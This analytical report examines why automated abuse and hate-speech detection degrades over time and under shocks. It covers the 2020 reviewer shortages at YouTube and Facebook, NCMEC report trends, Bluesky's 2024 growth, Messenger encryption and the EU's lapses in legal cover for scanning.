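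The third was to ask a large language model, OpenAssistant 30B, to label the posts without training it on the datasets. On the tweets about sexism and racism, its F1 was higher on the time-ordered split (0.715) than on the random one (0.643). The researchers suspect this is because the newer tweets were more explicit, since 8.4% of them contained a swear word, compared with 5.6% in the random test set. OpenAssistant did better than ordinary RoBERTa on the newer tweets but worse than the version trained on hate datasets. On the general-abuse tweets, it did far worse than both.

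### Whether large language models escape the problem

A large language model is trained on text from many years and can label posts without any examples from the platform, so it might be less sensitive to changes in language than a classifier trained on one year's comments. But it still has a training cutoff. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) shows that language models predict text best when it comes from about the same years as their training data. Their errors grow smoothly as the text gets further from those years, and faster for later text than for earlier text. Justen and colleagues found the same asymmetry in German comments, although predicting text is a different task from judging abuse.

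Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 models on hate speech, mostly language models of various sizes, plus two commercial moderation services. In the first experiment, the models labelled Reddit posts from Singapore, dated 2017 to 2022, without any further training. Most were worse at identifying hateful posts from later years and better at identifying harmless ones. The F1 of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, fell from 0.762 on hateful posts from 2017 to 0.603 on those from 2022, while its F1 on harmless posts stayed near 0.74. The researchers conclude that the models do not cope well with changing language, and suggest that they rely too much on older meanings of words. For example, "gammon" changed from a word for ham into a political insult in Britain.

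The training cutoffs make this reading doubtful. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, and that of several other models to 2022 or 2023, so most or all of the test posts were written before the cutoffs. These models may still handle recent meanings poorly if those meanings are rare in their training data, but the experiment does not test how well they handle language from after their cutoffs.

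A fall in the sample's share of hateful posts explains the pattern better. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts in every year, apparently because it labelled every post harmless. Such a model's F1 on harmless posts is 2q/(1 + q), where q is the share of posts that are harmless. Its published scores therefore imply that hateful posts made up about 50% of the sample in 2017 and 29% in 2022. With those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, but wrongly flagged about 36% of harmless posts in 2022, up from 31% in 2017. If its error rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, its F1 on hateful posts would still have fallen to about 0.64. On this estimate, the falling share of hateful posts accounts for about four-fifths of the decline, much as it did for the Italian tweets.

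In the second experiment, the researchers used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one had an ordinary word and the other a recent coinage with the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". A robust model should give both sentences the same label. Six of the 20 models changed their label for more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so for 9.4%. Google's toxicity service, Perspective API, changed its label for only 2.9% and had the highest F1. We would also need to know how often the models change their label when one familiar word replaces another to tell whether novelty caused the changes.

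Di Bonaventura and colleagues then ranked the models on four standard hate-speech benchmarks, which do not take time into account, and compared those rankings with the results of the two experiments. Seven of the eight rank correlations were negative, between −0.07 and −0.31, and the eighth was 0.19. These results do not support the idea that a good benchmark score guarantees good performance later. But with 20 models, every 90% confidence interval included zero, so they do not show that better benchmark scores go with worse performance over time either. The correlations could also be low because the datasets differ in platform, country and definition of hate. In the first experiment, models trained on more rounds of examples that people had written to fool classifiers did no better than a model trained on one round.

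Results from 2026 on newer models point in the opposite direction. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) labelled 1,000 Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. GPT-5, without any training on the dataset, scored an F1 of 0.599 on the 2013 tweets and 0.906 on the 2022 tweets. The published figures show that hateful tweets rose from about 18% of the 2013 sample to about 48% in the peak year. F1 therefore rose with the share of hateful tweets, just as it fell with that share in the Singapore data. The share cannot explain the whole rise in F1, because GPT-5's recall also rose, from 66% to 88%, and a change in the share alone (pure prior shift) leaves recall unchanged.

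Another cause may be that the older tweets used a more varied vocabulary. A model the researchers trained on Persian tweets from 2020 to 2023 showed the same pattern, with an F1 of 0.579 on tweets from 2013 and 0.884 on those from 2022. Training on all ten years improved scores mainly on the early tweets. The yearly scores are noisy because each test set contained only about 200 tweets. GPT-5 scored 0.823 on tweets from 2020, 0.697 on those from 2021 and 0.906 on those from 2022, and no plausible change in language would make scores fall and recover that sharply.

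The best fine-tuned model and GPT-5 both struggled with hate that used no openly hateful words. Such tweets made up 7% of the hateful tweets, but 31% of those the fine-tuned model missed and 22% of those GPT-5 missed. They often relied on a historical or cultural reference. New abuse that can be understood only by knowing about a recent event would probably cause the same difficulty.

Everyday words can also acquire a hateful meaning while keeping their old one. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) identifies 19 such English words, including "snowflake", from more than 20,000 candidate terms. It defines the harmless and hateful senses separately, so that engineers can check whether a moderation system wrongly flags the first or misses the second. It reports no classifier results of its own.

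*New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well systems detect new abusive terms in Chinese, such as "Android", which some people use to insult those they consider low-class. Of 490 harmful sentences built around such terms, Perspective API caught 5.9%, GPT-4o 55.8% and Google's newer Gemini 3 Flash 91.8%. GPT-4o correctly labelled 93.2% of ordinary toxic and harmless sentences, so its difficulty was with the new terms rather than with Chinese or abuse in general.

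The researchers also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to look up unfamiliar terms on the web before classifying a text. Its detection rate rose from 62.1% to 92.9%, slightly above Gemini's. For terms unfamiliar to the original model, it rose from 52.4% to 94.1%. This approach adapts to new language without retraining each time, which is useful when labels arrive late.

However, the test favours well-established terms, because Cui and colleagues included a term only if the first page of search results already showed its harmful meaning. An insult that spreads after a news event may be widely used for days before anyone writes a page explaining it, and until then a search would return only the harmless meaning.

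## What happened to detection in the 2020 lockdowns

In March 2020, as pandemic vocabulary spread rapidly through newspaper comments, the largest platforms sent home many of the people who would have labelled the new posts. Reviewers could not do all their work from home. Thorn, a US charity that builds tools against child sexual abuse, warned that moderators at home could not review abuse material. Meanwhile, traffic was reaching record levels. The Berkeley researcher Marc Faddoul wrote in Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* that platforms had largely handed moderation to algorithms, which worked less well in less widely spoken languages because there was less data to train them on.

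A platform's count of removals can fall because its classifier flags a smaller share of abuse when offenders change their behaviour, or because there are too few reviewers to confirm the abuse it flags. More abuse stays online in both cases, and the count alone is not enough to tell which cause is responsible.

### Two kinds of error

A platform that loses reviewers has to decide what to do with the flags they can no longer check. In the base case, the classifier flags 5,990 of 1,000,000 posts, and 4,000 of those are abusive. Suppose reviewers used to check every flag and can now check only a quarter of them. If the platform removes only the posts they confirm as abusive, it takes down about 1,000 abusive posts and leaves about 4,000 up, including 1,000 that the classifier never flagged. If it removes every flagged post unchecked, it takes down all 4,000 flagged abusive posts and 1,990 harmless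 ones.

Removing posts without human review takes down 3,000 more abusive posts but makes 1,990 more mistakes. That trade-off may be acceptable for child abuse but not for political insults. A platform can also ease it by sending reviewers the most harmful flagged posts first.

In August 2020, YouTube described two options for moderating with fewer reviewers. It could limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more violating videos up, or it could let its automated systems remove more videos that might break its rules. It chose the second option, knowingly accepting lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and more than tripled removals of videos that its systems flagged as possible violations in those two areas.

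### YouTube's wider net

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter (Tubefilter, 2020). Software first detected 95% of the removed videos (Axios, *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, 2020). Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 (TheWrap, *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*). Comment removals tripled to 2.1 billion.

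Mistakes rose too. Video owners filed about 325,000 appeals, up from 166,000 the quarter before, and YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives 41,000 reinstatements for the earlier quarter. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 25% to about 50%.

The videos YouTube reinstated made up 1.4% of everything it removed that quarter, which is a minimum for the error rate. The rate for all removals was probably lower than the rate of about half among appealed removals, because owners appealed against fewer than 3% of removals and people who believe they broke no rule are more likely to appeal. The range from 1.4% to 50% is too wide to be of much use.

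Video owners appealed about the same share of removals in both quarters, 2.7% and then 2.9%, but the share of removals that YouTube reversed doubled from 0.7% to 1.4%. Precision almost certainly fell. It may have fallen further than these figures show, because YouTube stopped issuing strikes, which are penalties against a channel, for most videos removed without human review, so owners had less reason to appeal.

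The increase in removals does not show whether viewers were better protected. YouTube measures prevalence with the violative view rate, an estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* gives a rate of 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2020. BusinessWorld's *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time* reports that the rate was steady over the six quarters to the end of 2020. That period includes the quarter in which removals nearly doubled.

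The share of YouTube views that went to violating videos did not visibly rise after the company lost reviewers, which is the best evidence that it avoided a large loss of detection. But the share covers all rules together, so a rise in a rare category such as child safety could go unnoticed. It is also unclear how much the extra removals contributed. Taiwan FactCheck Center's Chinese-language article *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* reports that 44% of the removed videos had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, presented this as a success for automated detection. Some of those videos would have found an audience if YouTube had left them up, but many probably would not.

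In September 2020 Mohan told the Financial Times that YouTube was bringing back more human reviewers, and conceded that machines had not been as precise as people. The company had already said it was sending returning reviewers where they would have the most impact.

### Facebook and Instagram put the worst content first

Facebook, which also owned Instagram, assigned its remaining reviewers to the most harmful content. Rosen (2020) acknowledged in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that, because it had fewer reviewers, the company had acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury on both services and on less child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram.

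The table shows how many posts about suicide and self-injury the company acted on each quarter. The figures come mainly from its quarterly reports, including Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), and those for mid-2019 come from VentureBeat. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* lists later changes to some of the Facebook counts, so small differences mean little.

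| Quarter | Facebook | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April–June 2019 | 2.0 million | 835,000 |
| July–September 2019 | 2.5 million | 845,000 |
| October–December 2019 | 5.0 million | 897,000 |
| January–March 2020 | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| April–June 2020 | 911,000 | 277,400 |
| July–September 2020 | 1.3 million | 1.3 million |
| October–December 2020 | 2.5 million | 3.4 million |
| January–March 2021 | 5.1 million | 2.6 million |
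| April–June 2021 | 16.8 million | 3.0 million |

On Facebook, the count of posts acted on fell by 82%, from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. Most of the fall came too early for the lockdown to have caused it. The company sent its reviewers home in March. At the previous quarter's rate, it would have acted on about 3.3 million posts by the end of February, so even a complete halt in March could not have brought the total down to 1.7 million. The 5 million was also twice the count of the quarter before. Only the later drop, from 1.7 million to 911,000, was clearly caused by the lockdown.

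Instagram's figures are easier to interpret. Its self-injury count fell by almost four-fifths when the reviewers left and returned to 1.3 million in the following quarter. Actions on child nudity and sexual exploitation fell from about 1 million to 481,000 and then recovered to 1.0 million (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*). Self-injury counts rose again at the end of the year, which Rosen attributed to greater reviewer capacity (*Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*).

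Rosen attributes the sharp fall in automated removals to the shortage of reviewers, who also help to improve the technology that finds identical or nearly identical copies. Suppose reviewers confirm 1,000 new images in a quarter and each exists in 50 copies. Matching software can then remove 50,000 posts. If reviewers confirm only 200 images, the same software can remove only 10,000.

Facebook's own count for child nudity and sexual exploitation rose in the same quarter, from 8.6 million to 9.5 million. One possible reason is that more of that content was copies of material already in the company's databases, which software can remove without a new human decision.

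The company was less cautious with hate speech. Between the first and second quarters, actions on hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million on Facebook and from 808,900 to 3.3 million on Instagram, which Rosen credited to better detection and wider automation in several languages. Nearly all the growth on Facebook came from posts that its own systems found, and the proactive rate there rose from 89% to 95%. That rate could also rise if a shortage of reviewers left user reports unprocessed, but this was not the cause, since Facebook acted on about 1.1 million hateful posts after user reports in the first quarter and about 1.2 million in the second.

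It is unknown how many of those extra posts were really hateful, because Facebook had mostly stopped handling appeals. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* reported that Facebook restored, without any appeal, 533,000 posts it had removed under its terrorism rules, equal to about 6% of its terrorism actions that quarter. So Facebook was finding some of its own mistakes, at least for terrorism.

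More than 200 Facebook moderators gave a harsher account in *Open letter from content moderators re* (2020), published by the British legal campaign group Foxglove. They wrote that managers had told them they would no longer see some kinds of content, such as graphic violence and child abuse, in their review tool. They described a system that removed important speech but left self-harm content up. The signatories were campaigning for better pay and safer conditions, and the letter contains no measurements, but their account of self-harm content fits the company's own figures.

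### What the counts reveal about recall

The number of posts a platform acts on depends on both its recall and the amount of abuse, so a fall in the count can come from a fall in either. Instagram acted on 21% as many self-injury posts in the spring of 2020 as in the previous quarter. If the amount of self-injury content stayed the same, recall fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, and if the amount doubled under lockdown, recall fell to about a tenth.

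Less abuse is very unlikely to explain the drop, because self-injury content would have had to shrink by four-fifths just as the reviewers left and rise again as they returned. Rosen also blamed the shortage of reviewers. So Instagram's recall for self-injury content almost certainly fell a long way, but how far depends on how much such content there was, which Facebook did not know precisely.

Prevalence estimates would normally help to settle this. But Rosen (2020) had warned in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition* that Facebook was putting removal ahead of measurement, and the company published no estimates for violent content or adult nudity for April to June. For suicide and self-injury, it said only that fewer than 5 in every 10,000 views were of violating content. A ceiling like this is nearly useless for detecting a shock, because a true figure of 1 in 10,000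 could have quadrupled and still been below it. Facebook's first global estimate for hate speech, 0.10–0.11% of views, covered the third quarter of 2020, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

The problem was not visible in the proactive rate either. In the second quarter, that rate was above 90% for every Facebook policy except bullying, even though the number of actions on suicide and self-injury had almost halved.

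Counts can also rise for reasons unrelated to new abuse. In the second quarter of 2021, Facebook's self-injury actions jumped from 5.1 million to 16.8 million. Rosen (2021) explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* that the company had fixed a technical fault, which allowed it to go back and catch posts it had missed. The extra 11.7 million actions suggest that recall in some earlier period was much worse than the counts had implied. They also show that the company records an action when it finds a post, which may be long after someone uploaded it, so some of the recovery in late 2020 may have been a backlog of spring posts.

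### More offending or more reporting

Official bodies recorded a surge in online child exploitation during the same months, but most of them counted reports, and the number of reports depends on how many people and companies are looking for abuse.

NCMEC received more than 21.7 million reports in 2020, nearly all of them from online companies. NCMEC's *COVID-19 and Missing & Exploited Children* (2021) puts the increase over 2019 at 28%, or about 4.8 million reports. Most of the increase came in March and April. More than 6 million reports arrived in those two months, three times as many as in the same months of 2019, according to the Star Tribune. That accounts for about 4 million of the increase. Over the other ten months, reports were only about 5% higher than in 2019.

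Viral videos probably caused much of the spike. Lindsey Olson of NCMEC said in KYW Newsradio's *Child abuse tip line reports 1.6M complaints in May* that a large number of reports concerned a few videos, which people were sharing out of outrage and to try to help the child. Each share is illegal and harms the child again, but thousands of shares of one video do not mean there are thousands of new offenders. Such copies are also the easiest material to find for platforms that use hash matching.

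The loss of reviewers may have increased the number of reports. Thorn argued that with fewer moderators to filter and rank reports, platforms would send more unfiltered ones to NCMEC and the police. The same shortage could therefore lower Instagram's count of removals and raise the number of reports reaching investigators. NCMEC cautioned in *Rise in Online Enticement and Other Trends* (2021) that high numbers can reflect a platform's size or the effort it puts into detection.

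Reports of online enticement, in which someone contacts a child online to commit a sexual offence or an abduction, are stronger evidence of a change in offending. Each report concerns a person communicating with a child, so copies of a viral video cannot inflate the count in the same way. These reports rose by 97.5%, from about 19,100 to 37,800. NCMEC attributed the increase partly to children and adults spending more time online. Better detection and greater vigilance may also have contributed. The lockdowns cannot be the whole explanation, because NCMEC's *2022 CyberTipline Report* shows a further rise to 44,155 in 2021 and 80,524 in 2022.

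The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, checks the reports it receives from the public, so its figures allow a partial test of whether people had merely become quicker to report anything suspicious. Between 23 March and 9 July 2020 it received 44,809 public reports, up 50% on the same period of 2019, according to its *‘Definite jump’ as hotline sees 50% increase in public reports* (2020). Analysts confirmed and acted on 5,367 of them, up 65%. The confirmed share rose slightly, from 11% to 12%, whereas quicker reporting alone would probably have lowered it.

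Even so, the hotline's manager said it was impossible to tell whether there was more material online, since more people at home could simply have come across what was already there. The accuracy of reports fell from 35% in January to 26% in September, according to Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF has record month as public reports of child sexual abuse surge* (2020), which uses the charity's own measure of accuracy, evidently different from the share above.

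A widely repeated figure from spring 2020, 8.8 million blocked attempts from the UK to reach known abuse pages in one month, is much weaker evidence. The Internet Watch Foundation conceded in *Online Child Protection during COVID-19* that it had no comparable data for other times of year and could not attribute each attempt to a person.

The clearest loss the charity measured was in removals. Between 16 March and 15 April, 1,498 of the web addresses it was tracking came down, compared with 14,947 in the previous four weeks, according to BBC News' *Coronavirus*. Analysts had already identified these pages, so the drop was not a classifier failure. The charity blamed closed or restricted hotlines in other countries, company moderators working from home and its own reduced staffing.

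Referrals from NCMEC to Europol, the EU's police agency, began to rise at the start of March, stayed high in April and were almost back to normal by May (Europol, *Exploiting isolation*, 2020). This matches the short spike in the US totals but does not independently confirm it, since both series come from NCMEC.

Evidence from dark-web forums does not rely on platforms' reports, but it is mixed. The number of files that offenders made available rose by almost 50% on one forum and almost doubled on another. Yet Europol found that discussions of grooming and extortion were much like those of a year earlier. It concluded that the online offenders were largely the same people as before, that those who had previously travelled to abuse children were probably more active online, and that it was difficult to tell whether the number of offenders was growing.

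Police records in Canada point to a smaller increase than the NCMEC totals for March and April. In 2020, recorded cases of luring a child online were 15% above the average of the previous five years, and cases of making and distributing abuse material were 27% above it, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *New Statistics Canada crime data shows victimization of children intensified during pandemic*. Police counts also have weaknesses, because they depend partly on the reports platforms pass on and on how many officers are available to investigate them.

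Judging from these sources, online offending against children probably increased, especially enticement, but probably by far less than the number of reports, which tripled.

The official evidence on scams covers their form more than their number. Europol described criminals selling products that they claimed would prevent or cure COVID-19, Expatica reported. According to The Parliament Magazine, Europol also noted how quickly criminals had adapted their goods and stories to people's fears and to shortages. Fake cures are an old kind of fraud, so a classifier trained on the scams of 2019 could still use familiar signs, such as a newly created account or a request for payment. However, few of the scams it was trained on would have mentioned the virus. Genuine sellers of masks and disinfectant were using the same pandemic-related words, so treating those words as suspicious would have flagged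 them too.

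## New platforms and lost signals

The platforms that sent their reviewers home in 2020 could still use years of labelled abuse. A new service has no such history, and a small one whose users multiply within weeks has too little. Engineers call this the cold start. Until reviewers have judged enough of the service's own posts, its operator can't train a classifier on them or measure the error rates needed to choose a threshold. It can use a classifier trained on another platform, but that classifier will be scoring posts written by different people under different rules.

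Differences in platform rules alone can make a classifier unreliable. Facebook removes adult nudity, while Bluesky, a Twitter-like social network, lets users post it if they label it properly. The correct classification of the same photograph therefore differs between the two services, which is an example of concept shift.

Familiar evidence can also become less informative. Suppose that 60% of the spam accounts on an established network are less than a month old, compared with 2% of ordinary accounts. The odds that an account is spam are then multiplied by 30 if it is new. If a surge of newcomers raises the share of new accounts among ordinary users to 40%, the same evidence multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A borrowed classifier that kept the old weight would flag large numbers of newcomers.

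### What a borrowed classifier loses

Researchers measure the loss by training a classifier on one platform and testing it on another. *Emojis as Anchors to Detect Arabic Offensive Language and Hate Speech* (2022) did this with a language model trained on Arabic tweets. Its average F1 over the classes was 0.726 on a separate collection of tweets, 0.682 on YouTube comments and 0.670 on Facebook comments. The paper describes some loss as expected, since tweets have a length limit that comments lack and each platform has its own audience and style.

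Earlier models had done much worse in the opposite direction. One trained on YouTube comments scored 0.54 on the same tweets, and one trained on Facebook comments scored 0.51. The models and training collections also differed, so the difference in platform explains only part of that gap.

Large losses also occur without any change of platform. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of such experiments, describes two models that each lost more than 0.30 in average F1 when researchers moved them from one Twitter dataset to another. Flaws in the original tests had inflated both models' scores, which explains part of the drop. In another study, which used four datasets, the loss ranged from 0.02 to 0.30. Datasets differ in how researchers found the posts and in what they counted as hateful. A new service that writes its own rules also changes what counts as hateful.

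*Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (2023) cites a comparison of four models on nine English datasets, in which the categories "toxic" and "offensive" transferred better than "hate speech". Transfer also depended on which group was under attack. An operator with no labels of its own would probably do better to start with a broad toxicity classifier and leave narrower judgements to people.

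*Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) illustrates how thresholds can fail on a new platform. The language model BERT labelled 75.4% of Reddit posts correctly, but its average F1 was 0.303, compared with about 0.224 for a model that called every post "normal". The area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks posts whatever the threshold, fell from about 0.98 on the original data to 0.645, where 0.5 is chance. BERT's confidence was also off by about 23 percentage points on average, so a threshold chosen on the original platform would have meant little on Reddit. The Reddit collection was built to study emotions, and that mismatch may explain some of the loss.

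Several groups have tried to build classifiers that work better across platforms. The 2023 disentanglement paper splits the model's internal representation of a post into platform-dependent and platform-independent parts, so that the classifier can rely on the latter. *PEACE* (2023) trained models on one platform at a time and tested them on five datasets, and its method consistently had the best average F1 across platforms. *Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection with Weakly Supervised Causal Disentanglement* (2024) found that methods of this family beat the others on average, while strong models trained for hate speech, such as HateBERT, did poorly on unfamiliar platforms. These methods reduce the drop in performance caused by unfamiliar style, but they give a classifier no information about what a new service's rules forbid.

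### Bluesky in 2024

Bluesky opened to the public in February 2024 and grew from 2.89 million to 25.94 million users that year. The figures that follow come from *Bluesky 2024 Moderation Report* (Rodericks, 2025), written by Bluesky's head of safety.

The first shock came in late August, when large numbers of Brazilians joined Bluesky. Until then, its moderators had dealt with most user reports within 40 minutes. Reports then rose to a peak of 50,000 a day, and the company had its first backlog of the year. It enlarged its Portuguese-language team, hired moderators through an outside contractor for the first time and added automated tools for high-risk areas such as child safety.

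A second wave arrived in November. *Last Week in the ATmosphere*, a newsletter about the network, put the load at more than 42,000 reports a day. At that rate, Bluesky would have received more reports in nine days than the 358,000 it received in all of 2023. Even if the roughly 100 moderators it had by January had all worked every day, each would have had to clear about 420 reports in an eight-hour shift, or about one every 70 seconds.

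Users filed 6.48 million reports over the whole of 2024, 18 times the 2023 total, although the number of users had grown only ninefold. People who reported anything filed about five reports each, up from roughly two the year before. Abuse may have become more common, or more people may have reported the same conspicuous accounts, and the totals don't show which.

Impersonation was one of the conspicuous problems. In late November, Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech looked at the 100 most-followed named people on Bluesky and found that 44% had at least one duplicate account posing as them. Two weeks later, Bluesky had removed about two-thirds of those duplicates, according to ABC News' *Bluesky finds with growth comes growing pains*. By then it had quadrupled its moderation team. It had also adopted a stricter impersonation policy in November, according to Engadget's *Bluesky's 2024 moderation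 report shows how quickly harmful content grew*.

Bluesky already had automatic spam detection, and after the Brazilian wave it began working to automate its handling of other kinds of report. The first results, for categories such as impersonation, came in December, at least three months after the first surge began. Automation cut processing time for the clearest cases to seconds but produced some false positives. Human moderators still reviewed every appeal.

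From the start, the company used an outside provider's classifier for images. It sends the provider every image, and frames from every video, and converts the results into its own labels. In June 2024 it judged this system 99.90% accurate. On the 36 million images and 2.5 million videos that users posted in November, an error rate of 0.1% would mean about 39,000 mistakes in a month. The June figure also predates the surge, and accuracy is not very informative when most images need no label. The system's weak spot was art, because it could not reliably tell drawings from photographs. Moderators applied a "sexual-figurative" label 55,422 times, usually because artists had appealed.

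How long Bluesky took to return to normal depends on the measure. Rodericks does not say when Bluesky was again handling most reports within 40 minutes. Appeals against labels were still delayed when the report came out, about two months after the November wave and more than four months after the Brazilian one. Bluesky (2026) states that in 2025, when it passed 41 million users, its systems "scaled to ably manage large, event-driven volumes". This is the company's own judgement, and a processing time would have been better evidence.

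### Offenders who are only passing through

Hash matching works on a new platform from the start, because the hash lists come from outside. Bluesky automatically removes any upload that matches a known CSAM hash, and it sent 1,154 reports of confirmed material to the US clearinghouse NCMEC in 2024. But its moderators also found accounts trying to sell such material through links to other services, and people trying to share links to encrypted chats. A post that only links elsewhere contains no abusive file to match. Bluesky responded by rewriting its guidance to moderators, which a company can do far sooner than it can collect enough examples to train a classifier.

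Websites that host abuse material also move. Digital Watch's *IWF data shows 63% of global child abuse content* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation acted on 310,437 web addresses in 2025, 63% of them hosted in the EU. It lists migration between hosting locations as one reason for such concentrations. When offenders leave a service, its removals fall and it may look safer, while the service they join has to recognise them without any record of their past behaviour. If they move to an encrypted service, nobody may be able to count them.

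### Messenger and the fall in reports

In December 2023 Facebook began to introduce end-to-end encryption by default on Messenger. With this encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation can read the messages, so the company's servers cannot compare an image with a hash list or score a text. The company can still use an account's behaviour, its public posts, and reports from people in the chat.

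The platform's dashboard may not show the loss. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 abusive items in the base case are private messages, and the platform encrypts them. The classifier still catches 80% of the 3,000 items it can scan, or 2,400. Recall over all abuse has fallen from 80% to 48%, but recall on the content it can scan is still 80%, and precision need not change either. In the earlier worked example, a labelled sample of all content would have revealed the drop in recall, but here it cannot, because the sample contains no encrypted messages.

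The fall showed up in NCMEC's totals. The centre had expected fewer reports in 2024 because it had asked companies to bundle related reports about the same viral event. When it undid the bundling to allow a fair comparison, incidents still fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 29.2 million in 2024, with the largest drop at Facebook, according to NZ Herald. IBTimes UK reports that Meta accounted for 6.9 million of the 7 million drop. NCMEC told a US Senate committee that encryption was the "likeliest factor".

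NCMEC is not neutral here, since it argues in *Briefly* that companies should not adopt end-to-end encryption without a proven way to detect and report child exploitation. But its explanation fits the evidence well, because a real decline in abuse would have had to happen almost entirely at one company, in that company's first year of encryption.

How much useful information disappeared is less certain. According to MLex, a witness named McNulty testified that Meta's reports had included the same viral and meme content "over and over again", as well as hacked accounts that led police to the wrong people. About two-thirds of the US police units that handle such cases had at one time declined to take Meta's tips. McNulty also described a "severe decline" in the quality and quantity of reports to the centre in 2024, but said they had improved since. The number of cases affected may be much smaller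 than the number of incidents. IBTimes UK reports that an internal Meta document quoted in a court filing estimated that the company would have been unable to give police data proactively in 600 child exploitation cases and 1,454 sextortion cases.

### Reading a falling count

The number of reports a company sends can be written as a product:

R = A × v × r × p

Here A is the amount of abuse on the service, v is the share of it that the company is able and allowed to examine, r is the classifier's recall on that share, and p is the share of detected cases that the company reports. Encryption lowers v. A shortage of reviewers, as in 2020, lowers r or p. A drop in v, r or p can halve R while A stays the same.

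A change in p can also produce a false rise. In 2024 the US enacted the REPORT Act, which requires companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking, as they already had to report CSAM. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records a 158% rise in enticement reports in 2025, to 1.4 million, and a 323% rise in trafficking reports, and it names the new law as a cause of both. Just over 300 companies filed reports in 2025, and five of them supplied more than 75% of the reports, so a decision at one company can change the worldwide figure.

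Meta made a similar point in a letter to US Senator Grassley, arguing that its high report numbers reflect its investment in detection, not a worse problem on its apps. The argument is sound, but by the same reasoning, a fall in reports does not necessarily mean there is less abuse.

Evidence on A itself has to come from sources that do not depend on scanning. Victims filed more than 5,700 reports directly with NCMEC in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024. Greater awareness could explain some of the increase, and these reports are a tiny share of the 21.3 million total. But the increase does not support the idea that abuse was falling.

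### The EU's two gaps

In Europe the signal depended on a legal definition. Some messaging and webmail companies had long voluntarily scanned private messages for child abuse under general data-protection law. On 21 December 2020 a new telecoms code changed the definition and brought them within the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications and does not provide for such scanning. The recitals in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) give most of the chronology.

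| Period | Legal position of voluntary scanning of private messages |
| --- | --- |
| Until 20 December 2020 | General data-protection law alone |
| From 21 December 2020 to 1 August 2021 | No EU-wide cover |
| From 2 August 2021 to 3 April 2026 | Temporary exemption from the ePrivacy Directive, extended in 2024 |
| From 4 April to 30 July 2026 | No EU-wide cover |
| From 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028 | New temporary exemption, which excludes encrypted messages |

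During the first gap, after a telecoms code took effect that winter, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) gives the same percentage and states that the fall took 18 weeks. No one has suggested that the code reduced offending. If abuse stayed constant, detection fell to about 42% of its former level, which implies that companies responsible for a large share of the reports had stopped or reduced scanning.

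The second gap began when the exemption expired on 3 April 2026. In March the European Parliament had favoured extending it until August 2027 with a narrower scope, but could not agree terms with the member states. On 26 March it rejected the Commission's proposed extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The head of Europol expressed grave concern that day, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. EUbusiness later reported the claim that providers' reports start up to 80% of criminal investigations into child sexual abuse.

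This time, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would continue voluntary measures, according to apd.cat's *100% of providers lose legal protection to scan messages* (2026). In late June, Meister's *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026) reported that German federal police were still receiving more than 10,000 tips a month and that the lapse had made no difference. The national total could stay steady despite a loss at one service, and these figures cover only one country. Still, the contrast with 2020 suggests that a legal gap reduces detection only when companies stop scanning in response.

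The replacement passed in July even though more members of the Parliament voted to reject the member states' text than to keep it. The vote on 9 July was 314 to 276, but rejection at that stage requires a majority of all members, including those who do not vote. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records this vote and the amendment that excludes end-to-end encrypted communications. The member states accepted it on 23 July, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

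The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), requires a person to confirm novel material or suspected grooming before the company reports it, while a match with a known image needs no such check. Any specific technology requires a data-protection assessment and prior consultation with the regulator, which could slow a company that needs a new kind of detector after a shock. Companies must publish their numbers and ratios of false positives, with the first reports due by the end of January 2027. They do not have to estimate how much abuse they miss, so these reports will not reveal a fall in recall.

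### The case for letting the signal go

People can accept that scanning finds abuse and still object to it on privacy grounds. The Council accepts in its recitals that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of every user of a service, almost all of whom are under no suspicion, and that the law must justify this interference as necessary and proportionate. It adds that encryption also protects children, and that victims need confidential channels to lawyers and trusted adults. Malicious third parties could exploit any weakening of encryption.

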